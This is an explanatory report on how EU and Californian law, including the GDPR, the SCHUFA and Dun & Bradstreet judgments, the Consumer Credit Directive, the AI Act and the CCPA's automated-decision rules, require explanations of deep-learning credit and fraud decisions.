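# Explanation rights and automated decision rules for deep-learning credit and fraud decisions under the GDPR and CCPA

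## How credit and fraud models reach decisions about people

Banks, credit agencies and payment firms use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, or how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. They then use the estimate to decide whether to grant the loan, allow the payment or keep the account open. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts fraud detection at 58% and credit risk modelling at 54%, ahead of every other use of AI in risk and compliance. Some of the newer models are deep neural networks, whose calculations nobody can usefully follow from input to result. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) give people rights over such automated decisions, including rights to learn how a decision was made. How those rights apply to deep neural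 networks is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns which company calculates what, how fast, and from which data.

### A loan application

Suppose a person in Germany applies online for a small loan, giving their income, their job and the amount they want to borrow. The lender then queries a credit agency, which collects payment records from many businesses and sells assessments of the people in them. Telecoms firms and energy suppliers usually do the same before they sign a contract, according to BIIA, a trade association for business-information firms. The largest German agency is SCHUFA. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, cites SCHUFA's own figure of about 68 million people on file, nearly the whole adult population.

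SCHUFA condenses its records into a score. The newest version runs from 100 to 999 points and adds up twelve criteria, and SCHUFA shows the person the same number that the company receives. According to PwC Legal, a consumer with no payment disruptions (defaults, collection proceedings, insolvency filings) gets 264 points for that criterion. The previous method, which drew on roughly 250 data points, is still in use. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of former industry-score customers have switched, and about half are expected to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks are switching slowly partly because they generally need their supervisor's approval.

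The agency itself refuses nobody. The lender typically combines the agency's score with the application form and any account history it holds, and its own model turns all this into a probability of default over a fixed period, often a year. A threshold then turns the probability into an outcome. The lender chooses the threshold, and it depends on the lender's finances as well as on the applicant. If the lender earns m on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on one that defaults, lending pays when the probability of default p satisfies

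p < m / (m + L)

If a lender expects to gain €80 from a repaid loan and lose €600 on a default, it breaks even at a default probability of just under 12% and refuses applicants above that cut-off. If the expected loss rises to €900, the cut-off falls to about 8%. Some applicants whose data have not changed are then refused, and an explanation of the model alone would omit the reason.

Staff involvement varies. ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks in nine countries told the European Central Bank about their practice. For most credit decisions, an employee decides with the model's support, while small retail loans are sometimes approved automatically. The banks did not agree on what "human in the loop" means, and at some it meant only that somebody would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

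### A card payment

When someone pays online by card, the merchant's payment provider, the card network and the bank that issued the card may each run a model on the payment. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Ant International, whose Antom brand handles payments for merchants. Every card payment triggers one scoring request. A first system computes facts about the current transaction and retrieves the recent histories of the user, the card and the device, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. It also looks up a precomputed summary of the user's links to other users. A second system runs the model and returns a risk score, on average in about 47 milliseconds. A third combines the score with the active rules and returns the decision. The whole sequence must finish within 250 milliseconds.

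Unlike a lender, Ant sets its threshold to meet an intervention budget of 0.5%. Its model ranks payments by risk, and the firm acts on roughly the riskiest one in two hundred. Whether a payment goes through therefore depends partly on how risky the other payments look. A fraud flag is a model output that marks a payment, application or account as suspect. It may lead to a block, a closed account or an entry in a fraud register that other firms can consult.

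### Why a deep network is hard to read

A points-based scorecard is a sum that anyone can check by hand. Logistic regression, the statistical method behind many traditional scorecards, has the same form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the applicant's data and the b's are weights that the lender estimates from past loans. One more missed payment moves the left-hand side by the same amount for every applicant. Lawyers and computer scientists call this an interpretable model because it is simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation. Górski (2026) makes the fair point in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that reading such a model still takes some expertise.

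Boosted decision trees are only partly interpretable. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the method adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left. A person can follow any single tree but not the combined result. The inputs are still named quantities that an analyst designed, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour.

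A deep neural network uses the named quantities directly only in its first step. It computes a list of intermediate values h₁ = g(W₁x + c₁), then h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + c₂), and so on through many layers until the last gives a probability. The weights W and c are learned in training, and g is a nonlinear function, without which the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Each intermediate value combines many inputs. No analyst chose what it measures, and it usually does not match any named concept. Because g is nonlinear, the effect of one input also depends on the others, so a late payment can raise the estimated risk sharply in one file and hardly at all in another. The developer can print every weight and write out the exact formula, but it is too long, and its parts mean too little, for anyone to give it as a reason.

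Newer designs use more than one row of data per person. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can process an account's history as a sequence of events. It represents each event as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with a weighted mix of the other events, using weights computed from the events themselves. The contribution of a €40 payment therefore depends on the other events in the account's history. A graph network builds its representation of a user partly from the users connected to them, so a person's score can change because of something someone else did.

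With such models, firms usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has decided. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the responsibility. In Górski's example, an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the person's data would have led to a different result, for instance that the same applicant would have got the loan at 50. People may want an explanation for recourse or contestability. Recourse means steps towards a different decision next time, such as cancelling some credit cards, and assumes the present decision is correct. Contestability is the ability to show that the present decision was wrong and have it overturned.

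### Models that firms have published

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of transformers from Revolut, a financial technology company, that can be adapted to both credit and fraud. The developers trained the transformers on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, including card payments, transfers, trades, messages from the company and navigation inside the app. Each field of an event becomes a label, a value and a time, with amounts sorted into percentile bands. During training, the developers hide some of these pieces and the network learns to fill them in, so this stage needs no record of who defaulted. One part of the network turns each event into a vector, and another combines up to 6,500 events with profile data, such as the customer's plan and balance band, into a single vector for the whole account. To get a credit model, the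 developers adjust 2–4% of the weights on past loans so that the vector yields a probability of default within 12 months. For fraud, they repeat the adjustment on fraud cases.

In offline tests, the largest version scored 130% higher than Revolut's existing credit model on one measure of how well a model picks out rare defaulters. It scored 12% higher on a second measure, the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. The share of fraud cases caught rose by 65%. Revolut gives only relative figures, citing commercial sensitivity, and a large percentage gain from a low starting point may still leave a weak model. On money laundering, the model did 47% worse than Revolut's existing system. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model processing each account in isolation, while laundering shows up in the links between accounts.

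Ant's model does include those links. It has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), of which about 1.7 billion are active for a given task, and it combines event histories, conventional table data and a graph of users. Although Ant was testing its own product, its test is stronger than Revolut's because it randomly assigned live payments to the new model or to its older ones. From August to October 2026, when each model made real decisions under the same budget, the new model's rate of chargebacks (disputed payments that the bank reverses) was 28% lower than that of the boosted trees. Ant's headline figure is a 38% reduction in overall losses across all the payment businesses in the trial.

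Han and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. On an offline sample, removing the histories cut average precision, which summarizes how well the ranking separates fraud from the rest, from 3.89% to 1.06%. With the table data alone, it was 0.81%. So most of the performance came from the histories and the links between users, which are the hardest inputs to describe to the person concerned.

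Visa has published papers on two of its own transformers. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes one trained on billions of transactions, and *TREASURE* (2025) describes one that also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks send when they decline a card. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, lists similar work at the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace.

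These papers give a misleading picture of ordinary practice if read alone. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that banks in the European Central Bank's workshops mainly used decision trees for both credit and fraud, and neural networks mainly for fraud. They warn against generalising from 13 banks, but other research supports their finding on credit. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) describes boosted trees as strong defaults for production credit scoring, and Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, call them the standard solution when a lender wants a highly accurate scorecard.

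Deep networks may be starting to outperform boosted trees at predicting loan defaults. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, and the best average results came from large networks that other developers had pretrained, mostly on synthetic tables. The margin was small. With 30,000 loans, the best network ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 76.3% of the time, against 75.4% for boosted trees. Near-ties like this matter to individuals because equally accurate models can give the same person different results, which is called predictive multiplicity.

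### How fraud decisions differ from credit decisions

A lender can take minutes or days to decide on an application and can pass a doubtful one to an employee. A payment firm has a fraction of a second to decide on a transaction, so any human review usually comes afterwards. The banks in the European Central Bank's workshops said their fraud models raise alerts in real time and investigators follow them up.

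Fraud is also much rarer than default. Baesens and colleagues tested their models on default rates from 15% down to 0.25%, which they treat as extreme. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), about 0.015% of card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 were fraudulent by number, and 0.033% by value. At that rate, 100,000 payments contain about 15 frauds. A firm that acted on the riskiest 0.5% would intervene in 500 payments, so even with a perfect ranking, about 97% of its interventions would affect honest payments. That share may well be lower at a firm like Ant, because online payments have a higher fraud rate than this average, which includes purchases in shops.

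Unlike most people who default, fraudsters try to defeat the model, and they learn from its decisions. In one sequence that Han and colleagues reproduce, a user whose payment failed tried another card from the same device and internet address, failed again, changed both card and device, and succeeded two minutes after the first attempt. Other fraudsters make routine-looking purchases for weeks before they misuse an account. Credit and fraud decisions sometimes overlap, since some people apply for loans under false identities, and a single application may go through both a credit model and a fraud model.

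Mistakes in credit and fraud decisions also have different consequences. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, that person goes without the loan or phone contract, and the lender never learns of the mistake because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A wrongly blocked payment may take only a phone call to fix, but a closed account or an entry in a fraud register can affect a person for years. Missed fraud also hurts customers, who in 2024 bore 38% of the losses from card fraud and about 85% of those from fraudulent credit transfers, a share that EBA (2025) attributes mainly to scams that trick people into sending the money themselves.

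### The two laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. In the loan example, SCHUFA and the lender are both controllers, each for its own part. The regulation applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. People can also go to court. Credit scoring and fraud scoring are both profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The regulation requires data minimisation, which means limiting personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. Article 22 restricts solely automated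 decisions, those a controller makes without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

The CCPA protects California residents. It covers for-profit businesses that operate in the state and either have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households in certain ways, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It exempts much of the data that federal financial law already governs. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce it, and individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. The agency has added rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. The rules apply to significant decisions, which provide or deny certain services,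 including financial or lending services. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the compliance date for businesses. Federal law already requires US lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse action notice, which states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them.

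## When European law treats a score as a decision, and what must be explained

Anyone a lender turns down can use the GDPR to see the data that the lender and the credit agency hold about them. Stronger rights apply only if Article 22 covers the decision. The company then needs a specific ground for automating the decision and must explain the logic behind it, and the person can normally contest the result. When one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan, each has a reason to say the other is responsible, and the EU's highest court needed two judgments to work out each company's obligations.

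### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained. This is stricter than the article's wording, which calls the protection a right and so suggests that a person has to invoke it.

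The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, a word that the GDPR does not define. The main guide to its meaning is recital 71, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no rights of their own.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. It still does if an employee simply confirms whatever the model proposes, though how much more the employee must do to change that is disputed. Finally, the effects must be serious enough. A refused loan qualifies, judging by the example in the recital. Whether a fraud flag qualifies depends largely on what the company does next. Declining a card payment that the customer can repeat a minute later is probably not serious enough, but closing the account or adding the customer to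 a fraud register probably is.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A lender that promises an answer within seconds would naturally rely on the contract exception. It then has to argue that automation is necessary and not just cheaper, a test that the European Commission has proposed to relax. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and prevention as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The recital is not itself such a law, so a bank that relies on legal authorisation still has to find a provision that authorises its decisions and protects the customer.

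If a company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to offer human intervention, let people express their point of view, and let them contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, that law must contain the safeguards. The CJEU used recital 71 to set a minimum for these, which includes the same rights plus duties to use appropriate statistical methods, keep errors down and prevent discrimination. A national parliament therefore cannot authorise automated lending without giving people the right to contest a refusal.

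Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Automated decisions may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The designer of a points-based scorecard can leave such data out, but this is harder with a transformer that processes a whole account history, which can include payments to a clinic, a church or a political party.

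The duties to inform people are in Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, as a credit agency does. Under both, the company must provide the information without being asked, while Article 15 lets people request it. All three articles require the company, in the same words, to disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and state the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. This requirement applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22, so a company whose output is not a decision can argue that it doesn't have to provide this information.

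### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA made roughly that argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it would not reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

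Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that nobody disputed that Article 22 covers the refusal of credit or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. It was doubtful whether the score counted as a decision, since producing a score is not itself a refusal of credit.

The CJEU took that step in December 2023. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Its stronger argument was that OQ would otherwise have no explanation, even though both companies were within the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she could not demand an explanation from the agency. She could demand one from the lender, but a lender generally does not know how the agency arrives at its scores. The Court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's probability of meeting payment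 commitments and a third party "draws strongly" on the result in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

A credit score therefore counts as a decision only if the lender relies "strongly" on it. The Court did not investigate how much lenders rely on scores. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. An agency elsewhere can argue that its customers treat the score as one factor among many. Strong reliance is harder to establish when a lender feeds the score into its own model along with income and account history, because the applicant can rarely find out how much the score counted, and the Court did not specify how much reliance is enough. If the lender then refuses the loan based on its model's output, with no meaningful human involvement, it has made its own solely automated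 decision. The applicant then has rights against the lender, whether or not the agency's score also counts as a decision.

Once its score counts as a decision, the agency faces a more serious constraint than the duty to explain, because it may produce the score only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The exceptions for consent and contract are hard to apply, since a loan applicant normally deals with the lender and not with SCHUFA. An agency could reply that the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might be the lender, but the Court did not rule on this. The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by law. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has a paragraph on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies calculate them.

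The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German provision is compatible with EU law. If it is not, the CJEU said, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the prohibition. The CJEU also limited how a parliament could remedy this. A law that authorises scoring must respect the GDPR's general principles, including data minimisation, and cannot fix in advance how the agency's interests weigh against the individual's.

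The reasoning also seems to fit some fraud scores. If a specialist firm scores payments or applications and a bank closes accounts almost whenever the score is high, the customer faces the same problem, because one company knows the method and another takes the decision. The Court ruled only on scores that predict ability to pay, so a fraud-detection firm could still dispute the comparison.

### Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

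OQ's case settled who has to answer such a request but not what the answer must contain, which lawyers had argued about since before the GDPR applied. As Górski notes, the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, while the articles provide a right to information about the logic.

In 2017, the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people had only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version includes it only in the recital. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the information when they obtain the data, before there is any decision to explain, and that Article 15 uses the same words. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information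 is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest. The timing argument is also weaker for Article 15 than for Articles 13 and 14, since people can request access after a refusal and often have no reason to do so before.

National courts mostly required only general information. Górski cites rulings from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court under which a company had to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning the importance of each factor across all cases. Courts also accepted that people need not be able to recalculate their own scores. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the CJEU before it rules, thought that people should also get the reasons for their particular result. In Górski's example, a model may give income half of the total weight in general, although credit history decided the case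 of the person who is asking. The aggregate weights would be accurate, but that person would probably draw the wrong conclusion from them about the refusal.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled most of these questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, CK, that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm then called Bisnode, had carried out an automated check for the operator and found her not creditworthy enough.

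CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more than it already had. It had explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the firm, finding that it had not given CK enough information to understand how it had forecast her behaviour.

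That ruling became final, but CK still received nothing new. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused on the ground that the firm had met its obligations, even though the firm had disclosed nothing further since the ruling. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the order, that court had to know exactly what the firm must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list was as follows:

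- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the firm had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the limits of an age band.

The expert also wanted the firm to add a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after it scored CK, so that she could check the answer.

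The reason for the extra list was that the firm's information seemed to be untrue. It included a score that showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the profiling that the operator had acted on rated her a bad risk for payments of €10 a month. The Vienna court concluded that a right to information is worth little if a company can supply false information undetected. But the additional scores belonged to other people, who also have data protection rights, and the firm regarded its method as secret. In February 2022, the court referred a long set of questions to the CJEU, which waited for its SCHUFA judgment before taking them up.

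### What the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached in their case. The court relied mainly on the rule's purpose, which is to let people put their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. This argument is close to Selbst and Powles's, and the ruling ends the older dispute for Article 22 decisions.

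The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court held that a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a system's complexity does not relieve the company of the duty to explain.

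Much of the expert's list was therefore unnecessary as an explanation to CK. A formula with factor values and intervals might let a statistician recompute her score, but by itself it would not count as an explanation. The Court treated the accuracy of the input data as a separate issue, which people can check through their ordinary right to see their data. That right covers data the company generates itself, so CK could demand the profile the firm had produced for the phone operator.

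In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with an estimated default probability above 12% could tell an applicant with an estimate of 14% that one fewer missed payment would have lowered it to 11% and the loan would have been approved.

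Commentators have sometimes treated this suggestion as a duty. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, lists the effect of a variation among the things a company must explain. Both the judgment and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), use the word "could". A company may choose another form of explanation, and a national court may find a counterfactual insufficient in a particular case.

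The CJEU addressed CK's two contradictory results separately. It held that if the Vienna court confirmed that the "actual" profiling differed from what the firm had told her, the firm had to explain the difference and the procedure behind the real result. This is probably the most demanding part of the judgment, because the firm must explain the calculation that affected the person and cannot substitute a tidier one.

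It also causes the most trouble for deep neural networks. The expert in Vienna assumed a scorecard with a value for each factor and printable intervals. A deep network has no such intervals. A company that uses one can truthfully disclose its weights and equations, but the Court would reject these as unintelligible. The company can instead give a short post-hoc explanation that people can understand, but it may not match what the network did. The Court had no such model before it and did not say how closely the explanation must match the network's actual procedure.

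### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both relied on secrecy. A paragraph of the Austrian Data Protection Act supported that position by excluding access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests have to be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

Instead, a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The blog post on *Dun & Bradstreet* calls this a first step, since consumers still have no direct claim to the weights that agencies keep from them. Companies can no longer simply refuse, and claiming secrecy is riskier than before because an official can compare the real method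 with what the customer was told.

The worry that led the Vienna court to ask its questions partly remains. If the company claims secrecy, someone will check its explanation. But if it makes no such claim and sends a clear, plausible and false account, CK cannot tell that the account is false unless it contradicts the outcome, as the account she received did. She can complain to the authority, which can demand all the information it needs but must first decide to do so.

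### Consumer credit: a lower threshold

Both judgments concern solely automated decisions, but in most lending an employee still makes the decision with a model's support. For borrowers in those cases, a newer law, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, matters more. It covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and "buy now, pay later" offers. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

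Under Article 18(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, the consumer has a right to human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Because the provision omits the word "solely", it applies even when a bank runs an applicant through a scorecard and then lets an employee decide, which falls outside Article 22 if the employee's role is meaningful. The model does not have to be a neural network or any other kind of AI. Górski regards this as a clear improvement on the GDPR, where the CJEU had to rely on interpretation to reach a broad result.

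The directive defines human intervention by what the consumer can ask the lender for:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- an opportunity to express their own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Recital 56 adds that the explanation should include the main variables, and that a review does not have to result in a loan. If the lender rejects the application, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the consumer without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell the consumer that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If the rejection was based on a search of a credit database, the lender must also disclose the result, the details of the database and the categories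 of data it took into account.

How much detail an explanation needs is still open. Górski observes that "logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that an AI system took part to a full set of formulas, and some of these may not be feasible to produce for a complex model. He treats the GDPR as an important guide because the two laws are worded so similarly. On that view, a lender would be wise to follow *Dun & Bradstreet* and neither offer bare formulas nor use complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

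The directive seems to go further than the GDPR in one respect, because it requires disclosure of the processing's effects "on the decision", while the GDPR requires disclosure of its consequences for the person. A lender would presumably have to tell a rejected applicant how much the automated score mattered. The applicant could use the answer to show that the lender drew strongly on an agency's score, and then go to the agency with a claim under the GDPR.

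However, the directive puts its duties on the lender, and the SCHUFA judgment rested partly on the finding that lenders generally do not know how an agency produces its scores. A lender that buys scores will therefore need the agency to supply enough information to explain them, most likely by contract. The directive would probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary phone contract is not a credit agreement, and mortgages fall under a separate directive. It is also unclear whether the directive covers an application that a lender stops because it suspects a false identity, since a fraud check does not measure creditworthiness.

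Not everyone in the EU can use these rights yet. A directive binds the member states, and a consumer generally cannot enforce it against a private bank until national law contains the rule. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 states that had not notified it of full transposition (CNA, *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*). By 1 October, 16 remained: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain (Jornal Económico, *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr*, 2026). The Commission gave them two months to respond, after which it could take them to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties.

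Some of the 16 may have notified their laws since then, and a state that has not notified full transposition may still have adopted part of the directive. Germany and Austria were on the January list but not on the October one. *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband, names the Consumer Credit Act 2026 as the implementing law in Austria. The association welcomed the protection against excessive debt but warned of high administrative costs.

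### The AI Act and the exclusion of fraud detection

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a third right to an explanation. The act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness among them. Article 86, which Górski quotes in full, applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. If the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so in lending it would normally fall on the bank, not the model's developer. As under the directive, an employee's involvement does not remove the right.

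Annex III's list of high-risk systems leaves out those for detecting financial fraud, so Article 86 does not apply to them. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose. A version of Revolut's PRAGMA that predicts default would be on the list, while a version that detects fraud would not, although the two share nearly all their weights. A customer who loses an account over a fraud flag has to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated.

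Even for credit, the right is not of much use yet. The act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponement covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, although it does not seem to cover Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter. A borrower who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 would therefore probably fail.

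Borrowers may not have the right even after that date, though this is disputed. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right (Article 86(3)). Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan, where the two rights largely overlap.

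The argument is less convincing as a general rule, because "to the extent" suggests a case-by-case comparison. A sole trader who borrows for a business is an individual, so a model that scores them can be high-risk, but they are not a consumer, so the directive does not protect them. Article 22 does not help the trader either if an employee took the decision. On this narrower reading, Article 86 would give the trader a right to an explanation, and it could do the same for some mortgage applicants. A borrower in a state that has not transposed the directive is in a worse position, because the bank could say that EU law already provides the right, even though the borrower cannot yet enforce the directive against the bank.

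The table sets out who owes what under each rule.

| Rule | Trigger | What the person can get | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | A company obtains personal data for solely automated decisions | Without asking: notice of the automation, meaningful information about the logic, significance and envisaged consequences | The controller that makes the decision, including an agency if the lender draws strongly on its score |
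| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person asks about a solely automated decision | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The same controller |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A solely automated decision that relies on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, a chance to state their view, a way to contest the decision | The same controller |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment for consumer credit that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to state their view, a review of the assessment and the decision | The lender |
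| Consumer Credit Directive, Articles 18(9) and 19(6) | The lender rejects the application | Prompt notice; where relevant, the fact of automation, the way to contest the decision, and the result and details of any database search | The lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on a high-risk system such as credit scoring but not fraud detection, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if EU law does not already provide one | The organisation that uses the system |

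## What Californian and US federal law require of lenders

The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. California, by contrast, lets businesses automate decisions about loans and accounts, but they must explain how the technology works and let people either opt out or appeal. These rights cover less lending than their wording suggests, because the CCPA exempts most of the data that banks use. A Californian who is turned down by a bank depends mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s that requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

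### The notice, the opt-out and the access right

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted its ADMT rules in July 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, according to the stamp on the CPPA's *Notice Publication/Regulations Submission* (2025). The text, published in the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), has been in force since 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT part, so consumers cannot insist on these rights until then.

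In finance, California defines a significant decision as one that provides or denies credit, transfers or exchanges of funds, deposit or checking accounts, check cashing, or instalment plans. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this definition does not depend on how seriously the decision affects the person, so read literally it covers the refusal of a $20 transfer.

The rules do not cover a decision if someone who can interpret the model's output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The first draft's definition also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA explains that it narrowed the definition to focus on higher-risk uses and simplify compliance. As a result, a Californian whose application is decided by an employee with a model's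 support may have no rights under these rules, while a borrower in the EU can demand an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive.

The table shows what a business must tell consumers before it uses the technology and what it must tell them if they ask afterwards.

| | Pre-use notice (§ 7220) | Response to an access request (§ 7222) |
|---|---|---|
| When | At or before collection of the data, or before the business puts data it already holds to this use | After the consumer asks and the business verifies their identity |
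| Purpose | The specific decision for which the business plans to use ADMT | The specific purpose for which it used ADMT on this consumer |
| Logic | How the technology processes personal information, and which categories of it affect the output | How the technology processed this consumer's information to generate the output |
| Outcome | The type of output and how the business uses it to decide | The result for this consumer and how the business used the output to reach it |
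| Other rights | How to opt out or appeal, how the business decides about people who opt out, how to request access, and the ban on retaliation | How to use other CCPA rights, and the ban on retaliation |

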